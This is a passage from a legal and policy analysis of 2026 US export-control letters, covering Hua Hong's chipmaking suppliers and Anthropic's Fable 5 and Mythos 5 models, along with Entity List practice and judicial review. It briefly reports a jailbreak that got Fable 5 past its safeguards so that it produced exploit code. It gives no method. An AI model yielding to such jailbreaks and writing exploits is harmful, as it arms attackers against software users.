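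BIS can soften this effect with a license exception. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created it for restricted factories that do not currently make advanced-node chips. Suppliers can ship older types of equipment to these factories if they notify BIS 45 days in advance, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the factory is not using the machine for advanced chips. The exception applies only if a company's Entity List entry mentions it, and BIS initially gave it to a single company. An entry for Huali could include it, which might let an older plant keep buying such equipment under the same conditions.

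A company is harder to remove from the Entity List than to add. Listed companies have had an explicit right to request removal since BIS (2008) amended the regulations, and BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare. But removal requires a unanimous vote, so any department can block it unless another escalates the dispute and wins. The company cannot appeal a denial under part 756.

Hua Hong has no comparable right to challenge the letters, because BIS did not address them to the company. But section 744.23(b) does not require BIS to get another department's agreement before withdrawing a letter. A Chinese chipmaker that hopes for relief through trade talks might therefore prefer a private letter to a listing, even though a listing would give it a formal procedure.

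### How long it takes to write a rule

According to the April story in The Standard, is-informed letters let the government avoid "lengthy rule-writing processes". BIS does not have to take public comments before it issues a rule, so consultation cannot be the main reason those processes are long.

Officials first have to draft the text. They choose the items, customers and destinations, set technical thresholds, and decide what to exempt. Other departments then review the draft. If the rule is "significant" under Executive Order 12866, the White House budget office reviews it too, normally for up to 90 days. After that, BIS signs the rule and sends it to the Federal Register.

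The last steps can be very quick. Docket numbers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seem to begin with a date. The number on its November 2026 rule about affiliates begins with 261027, or October 27, and the Federal Register published that rule 13 days later. On the same reading, BIS's rule on remote access to AI chips took three days from docketing to publication, and its December 2024 rule on chipmaking tools took six days to go into effect.

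Most of the delay must therefore come earlier, during drafting and clearance. For example, officials missed several deadlines for controls of this kind before BIS issued the December 2024 rule. Comments did not cause the delay, because BIS was still reviewing comments on three earlier rules when it issued this one, and it accepted new comments until the end of January. The rule's complexity probably caused some of it. The rule fills about 40 pages of the Federal Register, and BIS acknowledges in it that controls designed to spare ordinary trade tend to be more complex than broader ones. It isn't publicly known how much time officials spent on drafting and how much on getting other departments to agree.

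A rule about two factories could be far shorter. Under section 744.23(b), officials could have published a paragraph requiring everyone to get a license before sending specified items to Fab 6 or Fab 8a. The November 2026 rule about affiliates is only a few pages long, and BIS classed it as "not significant", which exempted it from the White House review. BIS might find it harder to class a restriction on a major Chinese chipmaker that way. Objections from other departments or the White House could delay even a one-paragraph rule for months.

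Reuters's explanation is right about a general rule on chip factories but less convincing for a measure that names only two factories. There, a letter mainly lets BIS avoid winning agreement inside the government and defending the decision in public.

Letters are also faster because their few recipients can comply quickly. A toolmaker that receives a letter about two factories can check its order book the same afternoon. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, explained the problem with broad rules in *Request for Meeting Regarding the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026). After BIS publishes guidance, data providers have to identify the companies it affects, software vendors have to add them to their screening products, and exporters have to test those products before relying on them. In the December 2024 rule, BIS gave companies until December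 31 to comply with most of the new tool controls.

BIS could have dealt with the weakness that probably prompted the letters by amending section 744.23 to cover factories being equipped for advanced production, even before that production begins. The amendment would have applied to Fab 8a and any similar plant, including ones officials had not heard of.

BIS's published guidance already goes part of the way. The December 2024 rule added eight "red flags", warning signs that every exporter must resolve before it ships. Several could apply to Hua Hong:

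- A factory that supposedly makes older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones.
- A new customer asks for a machine that the supplier originally designed or modified for a company now on the Entity List. If Huawei is moving work from SMIC to Hua Hong, Huali might well place such an order.
- A factory building is physically connected to one that makes advanced-node chips, in a way that lets production run across both. BIS treats the two as one facility unless the exporter can show otherwise.

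### Tools made or shipped outside the United States

Chris McGuire, who had argued in 2025 for country-wide controls, told Reuters that the April letters were a welcome first step but would have no effect unless they covered "all shipments from US toolmakers, including from their overseas subsidiaries".

Whether a letter covers such a shipment depends on who received the letter and what the subsidiary is shipping. Suppose Northside, the imaginary American toolmaker, has a subsidiary in Malaysia. The subsidiary is a separate legal entity, so BIS would be wise to name it in the letter or write to it directly. Section 744.23(b) does not limit letters to American companies, and BIS wrote to TSMC in Taiwan in 2024. If BIS named only the parent, Northside would risk a charge of evasion by moving the Fab 6 order to Malaysia to get around the letter.

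The machine must also be subject to the EAR. A machine that the subsidiary received from California still is, and BIS can use a letter to stop its shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai. But BIS cannot use a letter to stop a machine that the subsidiary builds in Malaysia with too little US content to count and outside every foreign direct product rule, because a letter can only require a license for items already subject to the EAR. A letter alone therefore may not be able to do everything McGuire asked for.

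A letter also may not cover some machines already in China. It can cover transfers within a country, but BIS defines these as a change in an item's end use or end user. If Northside exported an etching machine for Fab 8a before the letter and stored it in a Chinese warehouse, moving it to Fab 8a afterwards would not count as a transfer. If Northside had sent the machine to China for another customer, it would need permission to move it to Fab 8a.

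Even when a customer is listed, an exporter still has to work out which machines are subject to the EAR, as the Applied Materials case shows. Applied Materials sent ion implanters, which drive charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, through South Korea to a Chinese customer without a license. According to BIS (2026), the machines were worth about $126 million, and the customer had been on the Entity List since 2020. The $252 million settlement was the second-largest penalty BIS had ever imposed. It also required several audits, and BIS reported that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer worked for the companies.

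Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding" about how the regulations applied. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action. BIS did not name the customer, but Wiggin and Dana's account of the case is about SMIC. Applied Materials says the shipments began in November 2020, so the first ones may have left before SMIC was added to the Entity List that December. Until then, only the September letter restricted them.

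The company misjudged which machines still counted as American after assembly in Korea. An Entity List entry that covers "all items subject to the EAR" uses the same words for every supplier and doesn't specify which machines those are. In a letter, BIS could name the product and state that the restriction covers units assembled in Korea, so a toolmaker with a carefully written letter might be less likely to make the same mistake.

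### What "Footnote 5" adds

The December 2024 rule lets BIS mark a company's entry with "Footnote 5", which extends the listing to many chipmaking machines built abroad. The listing can cover a machine because its manufacturer used US technology or software to make it, or because it contains a component made with American tools. Almost every chip factory has some American tools, so BIS advises suppliers to treat even one chip inside a machine as a red flag that the rule applies. The rule applies only if the supplier also knows, or has reason to know, that a Footnote 5 company is involved.

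Whether the supplier then needs a license depends on where it ships from and where its ultimate parent company is headquartered. BIS largely exempts a group of partner countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands, on the grounds that their governments can control the most important tools themselves. The table below applies the rule, as BIS wrote it in December 2024, to a foreign-made machine subject to the EAR only through the Footnote 5 provisions. BIS created category 3B993, which covers a group of chipmaking tools, in the same rule.

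| Supplier of a machine for a Footnote 5 factory in China | What needs a license |
|---|---|
| American toolmaker's subsidiary shipping from Malaysia | Most of the chipmaking equipment the rule covers |
| American toolmaker's subsidiary shipping from South Korea | Only 3B993 tools, and only if South Korea has no equivalent control |
| Japanese toolmaker shipping from Japan | Nothing under this rule |
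| Japanese toolmaker shipping from Malaysia | Only 3B993 tools |
| Chinese toolmaker delivering within China | Most of the chipmaking equipment the rule covers |

A Footnote 5 listing for Huali would therefore largely meet McGuire's objection. Northside's Malaysian subsidiary would need a license for most of its machines, even if it built them there with little US content. A subsidiary in South Korea would have more freedom.

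The requirement may have little practical effect on SiCarrier, the Chinese toolmaker. Read literally, it could oblige SiCarrier to seek US permission before delivering a machine to Fab 6, if the machine was of a covered type and contained a chip made with American tools. BIS would struggle to detect that sale, let alone stop it, but it could still pressure foreign companies that supply parts to SiCarrier.

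Japanese and Dutch toolmakers could usually keep supplying both factories, subject to their own governments' controls. A letter cannot cover any of their machines that are outside the EAR. BIS could write to them about items that are subject to the EAR, such as a US-origin spare part for a Dutch machine, but nobody has reported that it did. FDD notes that ASML, the Dutch lithography maker, has serviced equipment installed in China, and that the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron has sold important products to Chinese companies. FDD wants Washington to persuade the two governments to tighten their controls, and to raise the possibility of using a foreign direct product rule without their agreement.

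Restricting Japanese and Dutch machines for Fab 6 would require a published rule. BIS already has a rule covering the most sensitive foreign-made tools going anywhere in China, but it exempts suppliers in partner countries. If BIS removed the exemptions, it could restrict the machines without naming the factory. That would probably cause a dispute with Japan and the Netherlands, whose cooperation the United States needs because their officials are better placed than BIS to inspect the companies concerned.

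### Which suppliers lose the sale

Exporters complained in the 1990s that private warnings favored competitors who had not received them, and the April letters could have the same effect. BIS can reduce the problem by writing to every American company that makes a suitable machine. This is practical for large etching tools, which few companies make, but harder for chemicals, spare parts and used equipment, because the sellers may include distributors and dealers that BIS does not know. If the letters also covered other materials, as Reuters reported, the risk of unequal treatment may be greater for those materials than for tools.

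A listing applies to those smaller sellers too, and they can check a customer's name against a public list even if they cannot find out what its factory makes. One of Reuters's sources said that listings matter most for obscure companies, because American suppliers may not know what those companies do. Hua Hong is well known, but the owner of Fab 8a may be obscure.

A published rule would apply equally to all American suppliers, but they could still interpret it differently, as they can with section 744.23. A rule that named the two factories would avoid this.

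No American measure can put all the world's toolmakers on equal terms. Even Footnote 5 can leave American companies worse off than competitors that manufacture in the same country. If Northside and a Japanese company both build etching machines in Malaysia, Northside may need a license for a machine that the Japanese company can ship without one. BIS presumably accepted this disadvantage in return for cooperation with Japan.

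### The Entity List after October 2025

BIS said in its December 2024 rule that it would add more companies to the Entity List as it identified ones that warranted these controls. Huali seems a natural candidate, but additions to the list had stopped by the time BIS wrote to Huali's suppliers in April 2026.

In a July 29, 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, Senator Warren said that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 9, 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). It had added 463 entities in 2022 and 465 entries in 2023. Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters that the gap between additions was the longest in more than a decade.

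The committee had continued to approve names. According to a June Reuters report, carried in Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), it had approved more than 100 companies that the Commerce Department then did not list, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. One source said at least 75 Chinese entities working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models had been through the committee. The report did not say whether any belonged to the Hua Hong group.

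People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the gap but said it used many tools every day, including the Entity List. The sources' account shows why the lack of a publication deadline matters, because the Commerce Department can hold back a listing that the committee has approved by not publishing it.

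The government also weakened the list by suspending the Affiliates Rule and its 50 percent ownership test. The test adds listed companies' stakes together (BIS, 2025), so a new chip factory owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another would be covered. Without the rule, BIS has to name the factory's owner separately, and a listed group can set up a new subsidiary that is not on the list. With the rule in force, BIS could more easily cover a project like Fab 8a by listing its parent.

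The suspension began on November 10, 2025, and was due to last a year. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) warned that the rule would then return automatically unless BIS acted. In August 2026, BSA was still asking whether BIS meant to let that happen. On November 5, four days before the deadline, BIS filed an extension until January 10, 2027, but did not explain why it had chosen two more months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presented the extension as helping to preserve the truce. The rule was still suspended in early December.

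The two Reuters reports, FDD's brief and Warren's July 29 letter do not link BIS's private letters about Hua Hong to an unwillingness to publish a listing. The April Reuters story mentions the speed of letters but not the gap in listings, and the June story attributes the gap to fear of escalation without mentioning Hua Hong.

The inference is still plausible. If Kessler wanted to slow Hua Hong's work on advanced chips without a public confrontation before the May summit, a letter would have suited him better than a listing. But BIS also sent letters in 2022, when it was adding hundreds of names to the list, so reluctance to list companies cannot be the only reason it uses letters. Speed and the ability to single out two factories could also explain the April letters.

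If the aim was to avoid friction with Beijing, the leak probably defeated part of it. In its account of a pre-summit call with Treasury Secretary Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, China expressed "serious concerns" about recent American trade restrictions. China did not list the restrictions, but Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Hold High-Level Calls Ahead of Potential Trump-Xi Summit* says they probably included the Hua Hong letters.

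## June 2026: a letter to Anthropic and the dispute over private orders

On Friday, June 12, 2026, seven weeks after the Hua Hong letters, the Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models it had released that Tuesday. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and *License to Model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

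Outside Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

### Eighteen days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

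David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It reported that several weaker models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, foreign attackers could get most of what the letter denied them elsewhere. But these were Anthropic's own tests, and officials may have had other worries. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government never raised this with it.

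On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter. It allowed "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. On June 30 the department lifted the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new automated filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. As with the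 2025 letters, the government got something in return for lifting a restriction, this time from the recipient rather than Beijing.

### How the letter differed from the Hua Hong letters

| | Hua Hong letters, April 2026 | Anthropic letter, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | At least a handful of suppliers | One AI developer |
| Items | Chipmaking tools and other materials | Two AI models |
| End-user | Two factories, and possibly the company Huali | Any foreign person |
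| Country | China | Every country, including the United States if the user was a foreign person |
| Legal basis | Not public; probably section 744.23(b) of the EAR | Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR |
| Signatory | Not public | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Publicity | Unnamed sources told Reuters | Anthropic announced the order, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later |

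The Hua Hong letters follow the department's usual practice, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes as restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

Lutnick's signature suggests that the decision came from the top of the department, whereas the chip-factory clause lets a much lower-ranking official give notice. The signer's rank probably makes little legal difference, since ECRA gives its powers to the Secretary.

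The letter relied on section 744.22(b), which lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using this section to require a license for every foreign person, including, for example, a Canadian programmer. BIS could argue that a narrower restriction would be easy to evade because a Russian intelligence officer could pose as a Canadian or hire one, but it did not make that argument in the letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also did not explain there which military-intelligence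 uses the models would assist.

The other ground, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lists no countries. It requires the Secretary to control "emerging and foundational technologies", and the text on LegalFix gives "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example of an interim control. Congress therefore approved letters for this purpose in the statute.

However, the section applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and a chance to comment. Officials could not have completed that process for two models between a Tuesday release and a Friday letter. The department might argue that officials had already identified a broader category that included the models, but neither Mayer Brown nor Harvard Law Review mentions one. ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would not remove the comment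 requirement, which comes from ECRA itself.

### Is using a model an export?

An American toolmaker that ships an etching machine to Shanghai is clearly exporting something. When a person uses Fable 5, the request and the answer travel over the internet, but the model stays on servers that Anthropic uses. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that BIS might be trying to control.

One thing export law could restrict is the model's "weights", the billions of numbers that make it work. Weights fit export law best because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But ordinary users never receive them, so a restriction on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

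BIS might also want to control dangerous answers. The EAR define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items, so an answer containing attack software might count as technology. But the letter named the models and did not limit the requirement to a particular type of answer.

The letter restricted access to the model. Under the EAR, a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies still rely on those opinions and that BIS has left them on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend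 export controls to remote use, which would seem unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Access could therefore give away some of the model's capability even if the weights are never transferred. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing source code. Still, BIS has not usually treated the possibility of extracting technology as a release.

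BIS could have avoided some of these problems with a published control. Mayer Brown suggests that, once officials know which technical features worry them, they could put models with those features in 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet listed elsewhere on the Commerce Control List. Every developer would then know which models needed a license, although BIS would still have to explain why using one is an export.

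### The July hearing

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. In his prepared statement (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*), he requested an increase in enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. The statement did not mention is-informed letters, but committee members brought them up.

Kessler told them that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send a letter. He is right about the EAR's end-use clauses, but his argument is weaker under section 4817, because that section depends on an earlier interagency decision about the technology.

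Under the same procedure, Commerce officials could impose the Hua Hong letters' license requirement on their own, but the other departments have a say in whether a toolmaker that applies gets a license.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about Fable 5 with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Jayapal said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement.

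Having experts elsewhere in the department assess the model is reasonable, since BIS has no obvious reason to duplicate their work, but an outsider can't judge the decision without knowing what they found. Anthropic says that researchers at the center later tested its original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes the department's reasons harder to guess, though it doesn't prove that the letter was a mistake, because even strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap.

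Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained more broadly that the government was increasingly carrying out major policies through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. His complaint applies equally to Hua Hong. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". That is a fair argument against unnecessary rules, but it does not answer Meeks, because a license requirement imposed by letter is also regulation.

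Another exchange concerned companies that had received no letter. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order calls this voluntary and creates no licensing requirement. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer take part. Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

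HSF Kramer cites reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved organizations. OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons, and it presented the step as temporary. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose its newest products in one evening would probably find such a request hard to refuse.

### Arguments for and against orders to single companies

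The case for acting by letter is strongest when a delay could do permanent harm. As Hoefer observes, a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread. If Sacks's account of the jailbreak was correct, even a few days spent drafting a public rule might have been too long. Attackers might also have learned from a detailed rule where to look for the weakness. And the government lifted the restriction within three weeks, once Anthropic changed its safeguards.

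Hoefer's objection concerns what happens when officials keep governing this way. Each letter becomes a precedent, and a series of them can work like a rule that nobody has proposed or debated. In particular, the government has not said which of two tests it is using:

- Under an incremental-risk test, officials would restrict a model only if it gave an adversary something substantially better than what was already available.
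- Under a capability test, they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if competing models had it too.

Anthropic's defense depends on the first test. The second is easier for officials to apply and lets them act earlier, but it could cover nearly every advanced model. Anthropic warned in June that the standard behind the letter would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to the whole industry, LBC reported.

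The chip rules deal with the same problem more openly, through the exception in section 744.23 for items with an uncontrolled foreign equivalent. A toolmaker can prepare evidence that such an equivalent exists, though the decision may go against it. Anthropic had no comparable published test to meet.

Private orders also make it hard to tell whether the government is treating companies equally. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. These facts don't establish that the Commerce Department acted out of hostility, and Amazon's report gives another explanation. A published rule covering every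 model with the same abilities would have made hostility a less plausible motive and forced officials to consider the harm to the whole industry.

Anthropic does not oppose the power itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, provided there were protections against arbitrary decisions. The company objected that this order did not come from a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

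Some critics doubt that export controls suit AI models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as machines with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. That is too strong, since Anthropic cut off its users within hours. But the argument does support using controls on chip tools, as the Hua Hong letters did, because a toolmaker can stop one shipment to one factory without taking the machine away from everybody else.

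### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate, so the first legal challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its software developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 the company sued the federal government in Washington, DC, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

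Legion asked the court to set the letter aside and planned to seek an order blocking its enforcement in the meantime. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute, and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also relied on IEEPA's protection for "informational materials". That argument had an obvious problem, because the letter cited ECRA, which has no equivalent protection.

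Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court did not rule on whether the letter was lawful. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the suit had been about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

Short-lived letters are hard to challenge because a federal court can normally decide only a live dispute, and once BIS withdraws a letter there is nothing left to set aside. Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but always end too quickly for a court to resolve. To use it, Legion would generally have had to show a reasonable expectation that the government would do the same thing to it again. Few lawsuits finish within the 18 days that Anthropic's restriction lasted, or the 40 days that Cadence's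 lasted in 2025.

Legion would also have had to establish standing by showing that the order had caused it a concrete injury that the court could remedy. The recipient of a letter can usually do this easily. Legion had received nothing from BIS, but it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, and its Canadian developers were among the people the letter excluded. It could argue that Anthropic would turn the model back on if the court set the order aside. An American customer with no foreign staff would have had a slightly harder case, because the letter did not require Anthropic to exclude it, and it would have had to rely on Anthropic's explanation that the company could not comply without excluding such customers too.

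### What a court can review

ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act rules out most ordinary challenges to a letter. In two July 2022 rulings, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, explained which challenges remain.

In the first, Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, wrote for the court. FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle allegations that it helped ship goods without the required licenses. It then argued that the department had no power to punish it for helping with a violation it did not know about. The court held that FedEx could bring an "ultra vires" claim, meaning a claim that the agency had acted beyond its legal authority, but that such a claim must meet three conditions:

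1. Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review.
2. The company has no other procedure for getting its claim reviewed.
3. The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

FedEx met the first two conditions but not the third, which requires more than an ordinary mistake in interpreting the statute. Judges also give the government extra deference on national security. The court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw late in an American football game.

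The ruling creates another problem for private letters. A freight company that carries a machine for a toolmaker cannot look up a letter that only the toolmaker has seen, but BIS could in principle penalize it for helping with an unlicensed export. BIS would probably pursue the toolmaker first.

The second ruling, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), concerned a Chinese company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labor, which the company denied. Changji argued that the part of ECRA creating the list mentions weapons and terrorism but not human rights. The court replied that another provision lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the act, unless a law prohibits it. The court refused to examine whether BIS had enough evidence.

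These rulings weaken several of the best-known objections to the Anthropic letter. The letter's worldwide restriction is strikingly at odds with a clause about a few countries, but that clause is in a BIS regulation, and the judges in *Changji Esquel* doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an ultra vires claim at all. Changji had also cited a pending bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power it was using, as critics of the letter do with the Remote Access Security Act. The court held that a bill Congress has not enacted creates no clear legal command.

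An argument based on section 4817 would have a better chance, because the statute itself requires an interagency process with public comment. A challenger could also argue that using a model is not an "export" under ECRA's definition. Even then, the government would cite the broad provision on which Changji lost and ask for deference.

Courts may have become less deferential since then. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) warns that the decision raises the risk of litigation for agencies such as BIS, which depends heavily on broad terms like "national security". The decision's effect on letters is uncertain, though, because the Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose review provisions do not apply here.

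Constitutional claims are also still possible. FedEx argued that punishing it without proof of knowledge violated its right to due process. The trial court considered the claim but rejected it because the policy was a rational way to protect national security. In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon over one set of measures, finding unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) noted at the time that a narrower case, over a different rule, was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington. Neither Anthropic case concerned export controls, but Judge Lin's ruling suggests that a company could challenge a letter if it had good evidence that officials were punishing it for its opinions.

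### What could Hua Hong or a toolmaker do?

Hua Hong could probably show injury if American suppliers canceled deliveries because of the April letters. Changji got a hearing despite being Chinese. But Hua Hong would first need to find out what the letters required, and even then its case would be weak. Controlling exports that could strengthen another country's military is a central purpose of ECRA, and BIS could fairly easily connect advanced chips to it. Even if Hua Hong proved that Fab 6 made nothing more advanced than 28-nanometer chips, a court following *Changji Esquel* would not reconsider the evidence. Constitutional claims would be harder still, since American courts generally grant foreign companies due-process rights only if they have substantial connections to the United States.

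A toolmaker such as the imaginary Northside would have no trouble showing standing, and it would have a copy of its letter. It would otherwise face similar problems. Northside might have a stronger case if BIS tried to restrict a machine built in Malaysia that was outside the EAR, although BIS's regulations also define much of what the EAR covers. The government could also argue that Northside should first appeal within BIS.

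For most toolmakers, the practical choice is to apply for a license or ask BIS to change the letter. Licensing may be slow. In her July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren cited reports that BIS had stopped issuing licenses on time. A lawsuit could easily take longer. Two years after BIS added Changji to the Entity List, the company lost its appeal and was still on the list. A toolmaker also needs BIS's goodwill for its other exports.

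HSF Kramer concludes from Anthropic's experience that cooperation may bring faster and better results than going to court. That advice is less useful to a toolmaker such as Northside, which cannot change what Hua Hong plans to make at Fab 8a. Anthropic could address the government's concern by improving its own safeguards, and it could offer early access to its future models.

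## May to December 2026: what the Hua Hong letters changed and whether a rule followed

### What the toolmakers told investors

Nvidia and Synopsys told investors about their letters within days. After the Hua Hong letters, the toolmakers gave investors much less to go on.

Applied Materials' *Form 10-Q* (2026) covers the quarter that ended on April 26, probably only days after BIS sent the letters. In its trade risk factors, the company describes export licenses and Entity List additions in general terms and warns that the government may "take measures that could disrupt our product shipments" or its services to certain customers. That description could cover either a letter or a new listing. The company doesn't mention Hua Hong or any notice from BIS in those risk factors. Applied Materials' *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the following quarter repeats the warning in nearly the same words.

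Applied Materials' executives did not mention the letters in their prepared remarks to investors on May 14 either. In the company's *Q2 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Brice Hill forecast that business in China would be "flat to slightly higher" in 2026.

One possible explanation is that Applied Materials never received a letter, since Reuters's sources only believed that it had. Another is that the lost sales were too small to report. American companies generally have to tell investors about "material" information, meaning information a reasonable investor would consider important. When Nvidia disclosed its 2022 letter, the sales at risk came to nearly 7 percent of its quarterly revenue. For Applied Materials, 7 percent of revenue in the July quarter would be about $640 million, or a quarter of its sales in China. Two factories could easily account for less than that, though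 materiality has no fixed percentage.

If Applied Materials did receive a letter, it had an unusually strong reason to obey. Its February settlement with BIS includes a suspended order that would stop it from exporting some of its products, and BIS could activate that order if the company broke the settlement's terms.

Lam Research was similarly quiet. Its chief executive had used an earnings call to disclose the 2022 restrictions. On the call for the June 2026 quarter, transcribed in Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), the finance chief, Doug Bettinger, said revenue from China had declined "as we expected it would". He did not mention export controls in his review of revenue, or explain when or why Lam began to expect the decline.

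Lam was more direct about licensing in its next quarterly filing, saying that wider license requirements had limited its access to China and reduced its revenue, and that the effect could grow, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). The April letters may have contributed to this, but the statement would be true without them because of the controls in place since 2022.

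### Why sales in China cannot isolate two factories

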